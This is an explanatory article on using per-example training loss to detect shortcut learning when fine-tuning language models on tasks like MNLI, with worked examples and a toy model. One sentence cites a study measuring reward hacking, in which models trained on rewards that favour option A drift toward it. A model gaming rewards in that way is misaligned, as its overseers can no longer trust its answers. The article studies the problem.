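# Per-example training loss as a sign of shortcut learning during fine-tuning

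## Shortcuts and the loss on a single example

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to solve its training task with a rule based on a superficial feature of the input. The rule works on the training data because the feature usually occurs with the right answer there, and it fails on data where the two don't occur together. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on and then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under the term "shortcut", which it defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but does not carry over to harder test conditions.

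Language models can learn shortcuts during fine-tuning, when a general-purpose model is trained on one particular task. One way to look for this is to track the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, on each example. If the loss falls early on the examples that a shortcut gets right and late on the others, the model may be relying on the shortcut.

### Fine-tuning and cross-entropy

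Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, using labelled examples of one task. BERT, a 2018 Google language model that appears in much of this research, first trained on about 16 gigabytes of text, largely by guessing masked words. To turn it into a classifier, a researcher adds an output layer with random weights, which produces a probability for each label. The labelled examples then go through the model in small batches, and after each batch an optimiser shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained the smaller version of BERT, which has 110 million weights, in batches of 32 for 20 epochs, or passes through the whole training set. Three or four epochs are typically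 enough for good accuracy on ordinary test data.

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. On a single example it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

loss = −ln p(correct label)

A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss has a minimum of zero and no maximum. A model that spreads its probability evenly over three labels has a loss of 1.10, so loss curves on a three-label task tend to start near that value.

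Loss and accuracy are related, but a correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label has the highest probability. With three labels, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.35 and 0.25 is right, with a loss of 0.92. If it instead gives the correct label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50, it is wrong, but its loss is only 0.80. Loss and accuracy can also diverge over whole datasets. Tu and colleagues saw the loss on held-out data rise during long fine-tuning while accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that the model's top choice may have stayed correct while its confidence fell.

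Training does not aim at any one example. In the notation of Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuning looks for the weights that minimise the mean loss over all N training examples:

average loss = (1/N) × (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_N)

Each example counts equally in this sum, so a common kind of example weighs more than a rare one.

### Word overlap in textual entailment

Most of the direct evidence on shortcuts and training loss comes from language tasks. The best-studied of these is textual entailment, also called natural language inference. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

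The standard training set is MNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built it from ten genres of written and spoken English and described it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Each paid annotator read a sentence from a source such as a government report, a novel or a telephone call, and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct given the first, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702 pairs, with the three labels in roughly equal numbers.

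It also gave the data an unplanned pattern. When all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, the label is usually "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. They conjecture that any entailment dataset written by crowdworkers would have a similar imbalance. A model can therefore do well on such pairs by checking for shared words, without working out who did what to whom. The rule fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", which reverses the meaning.

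To find out whether models use the rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They generated its 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and in every pair the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will get that half right and the other half wrong.

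### Three kinds of training example

For any one shortcut, a training example falls into one of three groups. A *shortcut example* has the superficial feature and the label that the shortcut predicts. A *counterexample* has the feature but a different label. A *shortcut-free example* lacks the feature, so the shortcut doesn't apply. The pairs below are all from MNLI. McCoy and colleagues list the counterexample among the training pairs that break the overlap rule. The other two come from the development set and are printed in Williams and colleagues' paper.

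| Kind | Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words found in the premise | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut example | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | 10 of 11 | entailment |
| Counterexample | A subcategory of accuracy is consistency. | Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency. | 6 of 6 | not entailment |
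| Shortcut-free example | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | 1 of 10 | neutral |

Overlap is a matter of degree, and researchers use different thresholds for it. The first pair has high overlap but would not meet a strict all-words rule because of "got". A shortcut-free example also lacks only the shortcut in question. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the word "never" is associated with the "contradiction" label in MNLI, with an odds ratio of 2.86, so a pair with hardly any shared words may still give the model another easy cue.

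The research literature has no settled names for these groups, and "unbiased" is the most confusing term. In *Curriculum Debiasing* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the unbiased examples are counterexamples, specifically the MNLI pairs with complete word overlap that are not labeled "entailment". *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022), which works mainly on a Chinese dataset for deciding whether two questions match, uses "unbiased" for shortcut-free examples. It counts a word as biased if the word occurs in at least three examples and at least 80% of those examples share one label, and it counts an example as unbiased if it contains no biased word.

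Du and colleagues' biased group is also mixed. The Chinese word for "handy" occurs in 35 of their training examples, and 33 of these have the same label. The other two are counterexamples to the shortcut, but they are in the biased group because they contain the word. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as earlier evidence for the order of learning they observe in their own groups, which they built differently.

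Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, divides MNLI differently, splitting the pairs at the median overlap. A pair counts as "shortcut-consistent" if it has high overlap and entailment, or low overlap and no entailment. The lacto-vegetarian pair would almost certainly be one of these pairs, which the shortcut labels correctly.

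From here on, "counterexample" and "shortcut-free example" are used as defined in the table, and "unbiased example" covers both. The distinction matters when reading a loss curve because a model that confidently follows the shortcut has a high loss on a counterexample, where the shortcut points to a wrong label. The shortcut doesn't point to any label on a shortcut-free example, so the loss depends on whatever else the model has learned.

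### What average loss and ordinary test accuracy leave out

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 980 of them and 0.05 on the other 20, all of which are counterexamples. The average loss is 0.11, about the same as for a model that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. Accuracy is 98%, even though the model gets every counterexample wrong.

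MNLI is more imbalanced than this. If all 261 pairs in McCoy and colleagues' count had a loss of 3.0, together they would add 0.002 to the average loss over the full training set. That increase would be too small to see on an ordinary loss curve and would have little effect on the optimiser's updates.

A model that relies on a shortcut can also do well on new data from the same source. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on held-out examples drawn in the same way as the training data, and these examples contain the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because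 it had learned to classify the shapes by their location rather than their appearance.

Researchers therefore also use challenge sets. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines a challenge set as evaluation data that bring out one especially difficult aspect of a task, such as overcoming a prominent shortcut. HANS is the usual challenge set for word overlap. McCoy and colleagues' BERT model scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always correct when the right answer was "entailment" but did far worse than chance when it was not, scoring 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but crowdworkers did about equally well on its two halves, scoring 75% on the entailment examples and 77% on the others.

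Averaging can also hide a shortcut within a challenge set. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT model scored 52.4% on HANS overall, about what guessing would give. But its accuracy on the three groups of non-entailment pairs ranged from 1.4% to 9.5%. Guessing would have got about half of those pairs right, so the model was following a rule.

Two models can also score about the same on ordinary test data but differ on a challenge set. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model for longer than usual and compared it with an earlier BERT model. Their model scored 84.5% on MNLI, compared with 84.0% for the earlier one, but 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8%.

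The problem persists in newer models. Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on a selection of MNLI pairs in which overlap agreed with the label 99% of the time. It scored 95.75% on test pairs where overlap always agreed with the label, and 81.05% on a balanced set where overlap did not predict the label. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models without fine-tuning them, alongside smaller fine-tuned ones. After every noun was deleted from the sentences, the systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. They kept 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators were asked to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that superficial cues in MNLI explain the difference, and that this kind of robustness is more informative about the benchmark than about the model.

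### Three questions about split loss curves

A challenge set measures a model's behaviour only when the model is tested, and building one requires knowing the shortcut. Training loss, by contrast, is available for every example throughout fine-tuning. A *split loss curve* plots this loss over time separately for shortcut examples and unbiased ones, so that the larger group doesn't obscure the smaller one. Researchers have used these curves to study three questions.

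Studies usually report that the model fits shortcut examples first. Measuring when it fits each group requires a criterion, such as the training step at which the group's loss drops below some threshold. The size of the gap in timing may depend on that criterion and on whether the slower group consists of counterexamples or shortcut-free examples.

Models fine-tuned on MNLI differ in their final accuracy on HANS. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but about ten times as much pre-training text, reached 74.5%, 22 points above BERT. Final accuracy doesn't show whether such models also differ in when they fit each group of examples, or whether that timing changes when fine-tuning updates only a small fraction of the weights.

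A low loss means that the model gives the correct label a high probability, which it may do for more than one reason. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could fit these pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. Loss may also stay high for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. One of the four annotators who checked the lacto-vegetarian pair chose "entailment", and *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) links this kind of disagreement to how an example's loss changes during training.

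Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a training set on which the loss cannot distinguish between two rules. Each of the 200 examples contains two numbers, x − 2 and x + 2, and the answer is x. "Add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" therefore both fit every example. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these data and then tested it on pairs such as 17 and 5, where the rules give 19 and 3. The model's answers matched the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

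## How split loss curves are made

To make a split loss curve, researchers divide the training examples into groups, record the loss on each example and summarise each group's losses at each point in training. To study timing, they also need a criterion for when the model has fitted a group. How they do each of these steps can create, hide or move a gap between the curves.

### Dividing the training set by rule

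When researchers know the shortcut, they can write a rule that sorts the examples. Lee and colleagues divide the MNLI pairs with complete word overlap by label into 1,807 shortcut examples ("entailment") and 295 counterexamples (either of the other labels). The two curves therefore cover only about 0.5% of the training set.

Lee and colleagues also split FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which the model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The shortcut is the wording of the claim. They take the ten two-word phrases most strongly linked to the label "refutes", as measured by local mutual information. This score rises with both the frequency of a phrase and its association with a label. Claims with more than one of these phrases are shortcut examples if their label is "refutes" (3,959 claims) and counterexamples if it is not (1,476).

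They leave out any counterexample that also contains a top-ten phrase for another label. Without this filter, the model could fit some counterexamples using a second cue. The MNLI split has no such filter, so its counterexample curve may partly reflect the negation cue that McCoy and colleagues pointed out. Plotting the counterexamples with and without that cue separately would show how much.

Du and colleagues find their cues by counting how often each word occurs with each label. They count a word as biased if it occurs in at least three examples and at least 80% of those examples have the same label. In LCQMC, the Chinese question-matching dataset they use, 15,866 of the 58,230 words are biased, and 98,260 of the 238,766 training examples contain at least one of them.

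This group makes up 41% of the data, partly because rare words easily count as biased. A word that occurs in three examples counts if all three have the same label. If the two labels are equally common and unrelated to the word, this happens a quarter of the time. For a word in five examples, where four matching labels are enough, the chance is three in eight. Some of the biased words are therefore probably coincidences, and the group includes examples with only a weak cue.

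Researchers can also pick out the shortcut examples by planting an artificial cue in the data, comparing paired questions or using an auxiliary biased model.

### Why similar rules give different counts

Tu and colleagues also count MNLI pairs that have complete word overlap and a label other than "entailment". They find 727, about two and a half times as many as Lee and colleagues do.

| Source | Pairs with complete overlap, "entailment" | Pairs with complete overlap, other label |
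|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | 2,158 | 261 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,807 | 295 |
| Tu and colleagues | – | 727 |

Tu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use about 393,000 training pairs, so the size of the training set doesn't explain the difference. The most likely cause is how their programs decide whether two words match, which neither paper describes. At least two details of the counting must differ, because Lee and colleagues have fewer entailment pairs than McCoy and colleagues but more of the others, and making a single rule stricter would have lowered both numbers.

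Small details in how a program matches words can move a pair from one group to another. "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" contains all six words of "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". A case-sensitive program finds only four of the six, because "Accuracy" and "a" have no exact match, so this counterexample drops out. The pair about American 11 goes from 10 matching words out of 11 to 8 if the program also leaves the full stop attached to the last word. Programs can also differ in how they handle contractions and in whether a word that occurs twice in the hypothesis must occur twice in the premise. For a second dataset, Quora Question Pairs, Tu and colleagues count 247 non-paraphrases in which both questions use the same words and 228 with 100% overlap.

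The threshold for overlap may matter even more. Tu and colleagues' loss curves cover all non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap, which is a different group from the 727 pairs. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) gives a reason to keep these groups separate. It defines overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for three epochs, then measured its accuracy at each level of overlap on SNLI, an older entailment dataset.

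| Word overlap | Accuracy on entailment pairs (%) | Accuracy on non-entailment pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 |
| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 |

The model gets most non-entailment pairs wrong only when the overlap is complete, so a group defined by an 80% overlap threshold mixes pairs that mislead the model with pairs it mostly gets right. This pattern comes from test accuracies after fine-tuning, but if training losses follow it too, Tu and colleagues' curve understates how slowly the model fits the counterexamples with complete overlap.

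In the lower rows, where few words match, the model favours "non-entailment", which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. This complicates the choice of a comparison group, because low overlap is itself a cue for "non-entailment" and not just the absence of a cue for "entailment".

No version of the rule for sorting examples into groups is obviously correct, so researchers can publish the list of examples in each group and redraw the loss curves under two or three versions. If the gap between the curves appears only when the program ignores capitalization, it is weak evidence about shortcut learning.

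### Separating the shortcut from the label

In Lee and colleagues' MNLI split, every shortcut example has the label "entailment" and no counterexample does. The same is true of "refutes" in their FEVER split. The curves therefore also reflect how quickly the model learns each label.

Suppose that, early in fine-tuning, a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.5 and the other two labels 0.25 each, whatever the input. Its loss is 0.69 on the shortcut examples and 1.39 on the counterexamples, a large gap even though the model hasn't used word overlap. It might favour one label because of the random starting weights in its output layer, or because that label is easier to recognise for some other reason.

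A remedy is to define the groups by label and feature together, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) does in its work on protecting minority groups. On MNLI this calls for at least four curves: entailment and non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, and the same two labels among control pairs with less overlap. The difference between the two gaps is then

shortcut gap = (loss on non-entailment − loss on entailment, complete overlap) − (loss on non-entailment − loss on entailment, control pairs)

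For the model that always leans towards "entailment", both brackets equal 0.69, so the shortcut gap is zero. If a model has learned the overlap rule, the first bracket is larger than the second.

The control pairs should resemble the others in length, genre and the mix of "neutral" and "contradiction" labels, and their overlap should give neither label an advantage. In Rajaee and colleagues' results for BERT, pairs with 60% to under 80% overlap come closest to this, with accuracies of 85.2% and 86.2% on the two labels. Pairs with very low overlap would be a poor control because the reverse bias makes the second bracket negative and inflates the shortcut gap. The best control group may depend on the model, since RoBERTa's accuracies are closest at 80% to 100% overlap, where it scores 95.9% on entailment and 92.7% on non-entailment.

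Researchers who build their own training data can avoid much of the problem. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) includes a task of telling attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. The study sets the shortcut's strength by choosing *p*, the share of attorneys who are men, and making 1 − *p* the share of paralegals who are men. At *p* = 0.95, a dataset with 1,000 people in each occupation would have 950 male attorneys and 50 male paralegals. Both labels then contain examples that fit the shortcut and examples that contradict it, so a researcher can compare the two within the same label.

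The study also trains reference models on balanced data, in which every value of the shortcut feature is equally common under both labels. A split loss curve from such a run would show how fast the model fits the 50 less typical attorneys when gender doesn't help predict the label. If their loss falls as slowly in the balanced run, the shortcut isn't the cause of the delay. But the number of examples in each group would have to match, because a model sees a rare kind of example less often and may learn it later for that reason alone.

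### Running loss and snapshot loss

A training program computes the loss on every batch to update the weights, so recording these values takes almost no extra computation. The recorded values are called the *running loss*. A researcher can split the running loss by group if the program stores each example's identity and loss rather than only the batch average.

The values are hard to compare, though. The documentation of Keras, a deep-learning library, gives two reasons why the training loss differs from a loss computed afterwards. First, training uses regularisation methods that are switched off during testing. One of these, dropout, disables a random share of the network's units at each step and usually raises the loss. Second, the weights change throughout an epoch. The loss for an example in the first batch comes from a less trained model than the loss for an example in the last batch,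 yet both enter the same epoch average.

In later epochs, the running loss can rise from the first batches to the last even while the model improves overall. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, trained small BERT models from scratch and found that the loss dropped sharply at the start of each epoch and then climbed until the next one. The pattern nearly vanished when the examples came in the same order in every epoch. It disappeared when each batch was drawn at random from the full dataset, without epochs.

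The sawtooth pattern arises partly because the model has gone longer without seeing the examples that come late in an epoch. With a new random order in each epoch, the average time since an example last appeared grows from half an epoch at the start to one and a half epochs at the end, which gives the model more time to forget what it learned from that example. Liu and Ma also trace the pattern to Adam, the usual optimiser for these models, which adjusts its step sizes to recent gradients. The sawtooth was stronger in larger models, so a difference in running loss between a small and a large model could reflect this effect as well as any difference in learning.

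The running loss also never measures a whole rare group at one point in training, because each example appears only once per epoch. With batches of 32, an epoch of MNLI has about 12,270 steps, so one of Lee and colleagues' 295 counterexamples appears roughly every 42 steps.

Smoothing makes such a curve easier to read but shifts it in time. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) logs the loss every 10 steps and averages each value with the two before and the two after it, so the smoothed curve can start to fall up to 20 steps before the loss does. An average over past values lags behind the loss instead. Unsmoothed values can also mislead. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which fine-tunes a model with 120 billion weights, reports a loss of 1.520 at step 5059 and 1.862 at step 5184, while the average over the 100 steps up to step 5161 was 1.780. With a threshold of 1.6, the loss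 at step 5059 would have counted as a success.

*Snapshot loss* avoids most of these problems. At chosen steps, the researcher freezes the weights, turns off dropout and computes the loss on the same list of examples from each group, so every example in a snapshot is evaluated with the same model. This adds a modest amount of computation when the groups are small. Lee and colleagues' two MNLI groups fill 66 batches of 32, so a snapshot every 500 steps would take about 1,600 extra batches per epoch, none of which requires a weight update.

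The first snapshot should come before training starts, and the next few should follow closely, because the loss often changes fastest at the beginning. Tu and colleagues plot their losses once per epoch, which can't show the order of events within the first 12,000 steps. To check whether the spacing affects a result, a researcher can remove some snapshots and repeat the analysis. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this kind of test on saved versions of language models, but notes that the test reuses the same training runs and so isn't an independent replication.

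Du and colleagues instead vary the order of the training data. They plot the training loss for runs in which each epoch presents all the biased examples first, all of them last, or all examples in random order. In the sorted runs, the model has just trained on the first group when it reaches the second, so the losses on the two groups may differ from what they would be if the examples were mixed.

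### Loss on a generated answer

A classifier such as BERT gives one probability for each label. A generative language model instead writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own loss. The usual loss for one example is the average over the answer:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(token₁) + ln p(token₂) + … + ln p(token_T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the correct answer, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the correct tokens before it. The program masks the prompt tokens, leaving them out of the average, as *Reversible Foundations* does in its training on questions and answers. Otherwise a long premise would dominate the average, and the curve would mostly show how well the model predicts the premise.

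Even within the answer, some tokens are much easier than others. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which fine-tunes language models on planning problems in graphs, includes the token that marks the end of the text in its measure of accuracy. This shifts the level at which accuracy pauses after the first stage of learning. Loss can shift in the same way. If a model guesses among four equally likely one-token answers, its loss on the answer is 1.39. If it also predicts the end marker with certainty, the average over both tokens is 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, a group would then count as fitted while the model was still guessing.

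The wording of the labels can also bring back the class confound. Suppose "entailment" is one token and "not entailment" is two, and the second is almost certain after "not". Averaging over tokens then roughly halves the loss on every "not entailment" example. Using labels of equal length, or measuring the loss only on the token where the possible answers diverge, removes this difference.

For generative models, it is also necessary to measure the loss before fine-tuning. A classifier with a new three-label output layer tends to start with a loss near 1.10 for every group, but a language model's starting loss is already lower on some texts than on others. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B separately on records of computer tasks carried out by each of four other models, using identical settings. The final loss was 0.183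 on the records from DeepSeek-V3.2 and between 0.063 and 0.070 on the other three sets. The gap lasted throughout training, and the paper attributes it to a mismatch between DeepSeek's usual behavior and the behavior to which Qwen already assigned high probability.

Two groups of examples could have different loss curves without any shortcut. If the shortcut examples have more predictable answers from the start, their curve will be lower at step 100 even if the model has learned nothing about the shortcut. A plot that starts at step 100 wouldn't show that the gap was already there when fine-tuning began.

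### Summarising a group

Most split curves show the mean loss of each group. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few examples with very high loss can greatly raise the mean. If 280 of 295 counterexamples have a loss of 0.05 and the other 15 have a loss of 6, the mean is 0.35 and the median is 0.05. The mean alone makes it look as if the model is still learning the group, although it has fitted 95% of it. The other 15 examples may have wrong labels.

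The median has the opposite weakness. It would still be 0.05 if 40% of the examples in the group had a loss of 6. Plotting several quantiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, shows whether the loss is changing across the whole group or only part of it.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such differences within a group. In its simplified model, each example has its own strength of the intended feature, β_core, and of the shortcut feature, β_short. The paper calculates how the margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct label, speeds up or slows down:

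shortcut example: acceleration = −(β_core × C_core + β_short × C_short) / 8n²

counterexample: acceleration = −(β_core × C_core − β_short × C_short) / 8n²

The two C values are the same for all examples, and n is the number of training examples. The margin of a shortcut example always slows down. For a counterexample, the sign depends on which term is larger, so the margin speeds up if the shortcut feature dominates and slows down if the intended feature does. So two counterexamples can have curves that bend in opposite directions, and their average may not look like either one.

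Another approach is to summarise each example over all of training. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) uses data maps, which plot each example by the mean and standard deviation of its correct-label probability across epochs. It applies them to subgroups of test images, such as chest X-rays from two scanners. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) uses a simpler score, the share of epochs in which the model classifies an example correctly.

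The mean and standard deviation can both reveal a hard subgroup, but they discard the order of the probabilities. An example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 over four epochs has the same mean and standard deviation as one with 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A split loss curve shows that the model has learned the first example and forgotten the second.

Curves for small groups are also noisier. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean is about 0.02 for 1,807 examples, 0.06 for 295 and 0.22 for 20. These figures account only for the choice of examples, and the random seed adds more variation because it sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

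Variation between seeds can be much larger on examples the shortcut gets wrong. Across five seeds, the accuracy of Tu and colleagues' BERT model had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on MNLI and 3.4 points on HANS. For RoBERTa over three seeds, Rajaee and colleagues report a spread of 0.2 points on MNLI and 7.8 points on the non-entailment half of HANS. These figures are for test accuracy rather than training loss, but they make it unwise to judge the loss curve for counterexamples from one run.

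Averaging the curves of several runs can also mislead. If the loss drops suddenly at step 100 in one run and at step 300 in another, the mean curve has two smaller drops, a pattern that neither run had. It is safer to measure the gap between the groups within each run and then compare the gaps across runs.

### Defining the fitting time

Papers often describe when examples are fitted without giving a numerical threshold. For example, Tu and colleagues refer to "near-zero loss" and Lee and colleagues to convergence. Their plots show which curve is lower, but readers can't use them to work out a fitting time that another study could reproduce.

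The simplest definition is the first step at which a group's loss falls below a fixed value, such as 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82 for the correct label. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies a similar criterion to behaviour instead of loss. Its models learn from rewards on multiple-choice questions that favour option A, and it marks the first checkpoint at which a model chooses A on 75% of unbiased validation questions.

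An example's loss may fall below the threshold and later rise above it again. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) distinguishes the first time a network classifies an example correctly from later forgetting events, when a correct prediction becomes wrong. An example is "unforgettable" only if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again. The equivalent for a loss curve is the first snapshot after which the loss stays below the threshold. Using that snapshot also avoids counting a brief dip caused by noise or the start of an epoch.

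*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) also uses a lasting criterion. It defines an example's iteration learned as the step from which the model's prediction for that example stays the same until the end of training. To compare networks that train at different speeds, the study rescales these times so that 0 is the start of training and 1 is the 95th percentile. The final prediction doesn't have to be correct, so the iteration learned isn't always the step at which the model fits the example's label. A counterexample still has an iteration learned if the model ends up applying the shortcut to it.

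Even with perfectly smooth curves, the choice of criterion can decide which group looks slower. Suppose group A starts at a loss of 0.4 and group B at 1.6. Both decay exponentially and lose three quarters of their loss in 300 steps:

loss of A = 0.4 × 2^(−step/150)

loss of B = 1.6 × 2^(−step/150)

| Step | Loss of group A | Loss of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 150 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
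| 300 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 450 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Whether the model learns A or B faster depends on how speed is measured. With a threshold of 0.2, the model fits A at step 150 and B at step 450, so B takes three times as long by that measure. If speed is the time it takes the loss to halve, the model learns both groups equally fast, since each group's loss halves every 150 steps. If speed is the amount of loss removed, the model learns B faster, since B's loss falls by 0.8 in the first 150 steps and A's falls by 0.2.

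Trying several thresholds doesn't settle the matter, because a constant delay can come entirely from the starting losses. B needs two more halvings than A to reach any threshold below 0.4, so it crosses 300 steps later. The ratio between the times does change with the threshold. At 0.05, A takes 450 steps and B takes 750, so B now seems to take only 1.7 times as long.

A fixed threshold is suited to finding when the model gives the correct answers a high probability. A relative measure, such as the time to halve the starting loss, is better for comparing speeds of learning. It works poorly if a group's loss starts near zero, or if wrong labels keep the loss from falling far. It can also mislead if the loss on counterexamples first rises because the model is learning the shortcut. The halving time then includes the rise, so it is longer than it would be if measured from the peak. Reporting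 the starting loss and the peak along with both fitting times lets a reader tell these cases apart.

The spacing of the snapshots limits all of these measures. With a snapshot every 100 steps, the loss in the example would first be below 0.2 at step 200 for group A and step 500 for group B, which preserves the 300-step gap. With one snapshot per epoch of MNLI, both groups would already be below 0.2 at the first snapshot after training began, and the gap would disappear.

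## Why the loss on shortcut examples falls first

A model can fit shortcut examples early and counterexamples late even if every label is correct and the task is easy. The delay comes from how gradient descent adds up the examples' gradients, and a model with two weights is enough to show this.

### A model with two weights

Suppose each input consists of two numbers and the label y is +1 or −1. The first number, the task coordinate, always equals y. The second, the shortcut coordinate, equals By in a fraction p of the examples (the shortcut examples) and −By in the rest (the counterexamples). B is the size of the shortcut coordinate relative to the task coordinate.

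A logistic model multiplies the task coordinate by a weight u and the shortcut coordinate by a weight v, adds the results and turns this score into a probability. The loss depends on the margin, which is the score times y and is positive when the model favours the correct label:

margin on a shortcut example = u + Bv

margin on a counterexample = u − Bv

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

Raising v therefore lowers the loss on shortcut examples and raises it on counterexamples. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over the whole training set before each update. With a step size of 1, an update changes the weights as follows:

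change in u = p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₂

change in v = B × [p × e₁ − (1 − p) × e₂]

Here e₁ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on a shortcut example, and e₂ is the same for a counterexample. Training on either group increases u, but the two groups move v in opposite directions. The more wrong the model is about an example, the more that example changes u and v.

If both weights start at zero, e₁ and e₂ are both ½. The first update then sets u to ½ and v to B(2p − 1)/2, which gives

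margin on a counterexample = ½ × [1 − B²(2p − 1)]

The margin started at zero, so the loss on counterexamples initially rises exactly when B²(2p − 1) is greater than 1. A different step size would change the size of this margin but not its sign. B is squared because it affects both how fast v grows and how much v changes the score. If the two coordinates are the same size (B = 1), the loss on counterexamples can't rise at first, however common the shortcut examples are; it only falls more slowly. With B = 2, it rises if more than 62.5% of the examples fit the shortcut.

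For B = 2 and p = 0.95, B²(2p − 1) is 3.6. The table shows the results for these values, including the loss on a shortcut-free example, which has a shortcut coordinate of 0 and isn't in the training data.

| Step | u | v | Loss on shortcut examples | Loss on counterexamples | Mean training loss | Loss on a shortcut-free example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
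| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.096 | 1.541 | 0.168 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.071 | 1.591 | 0.147 | 0.428 |
| 10 | 1.278 | 1.071 | 0.032 | 1.215 | 0.091 | 0.246 |
| 20 | 1.844 | 0.963 | 0.023 | 0.735 | 0.058 | 0.147 |
| 22 | 1.937 | 0.945 | 0.022 | 0.670 | 0.054 | 0.135 |

The first update removes most of the loss on the shortcut examples and more than doubles the loss on the counterexamples. The mean loss falls throughout, and is only 0.147 when the loss on the counterexamples peaks after step 2. The model first classifies the counterexamples correctly after step 22.

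After step 1, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.79 on a counterexample and 0.09 on a shortcut example, so each counterexample pushes v down almost nine times as hard as a shortcut example pushes it up. But there are 19 shortcut examples for every counterexample, so v keeps growing. It peaks at 1.091 after step 6, when each counterexample pushes just over 19 times as hard. The loss on counterexamples starts to fall before v peaks because u grows faster than Bv from step 3 onwards.

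When the model first gets the counterexamples right, v is 0.945, higher than after step 1. The task weight is now larger than the shortcut weight, but the model still uses both.

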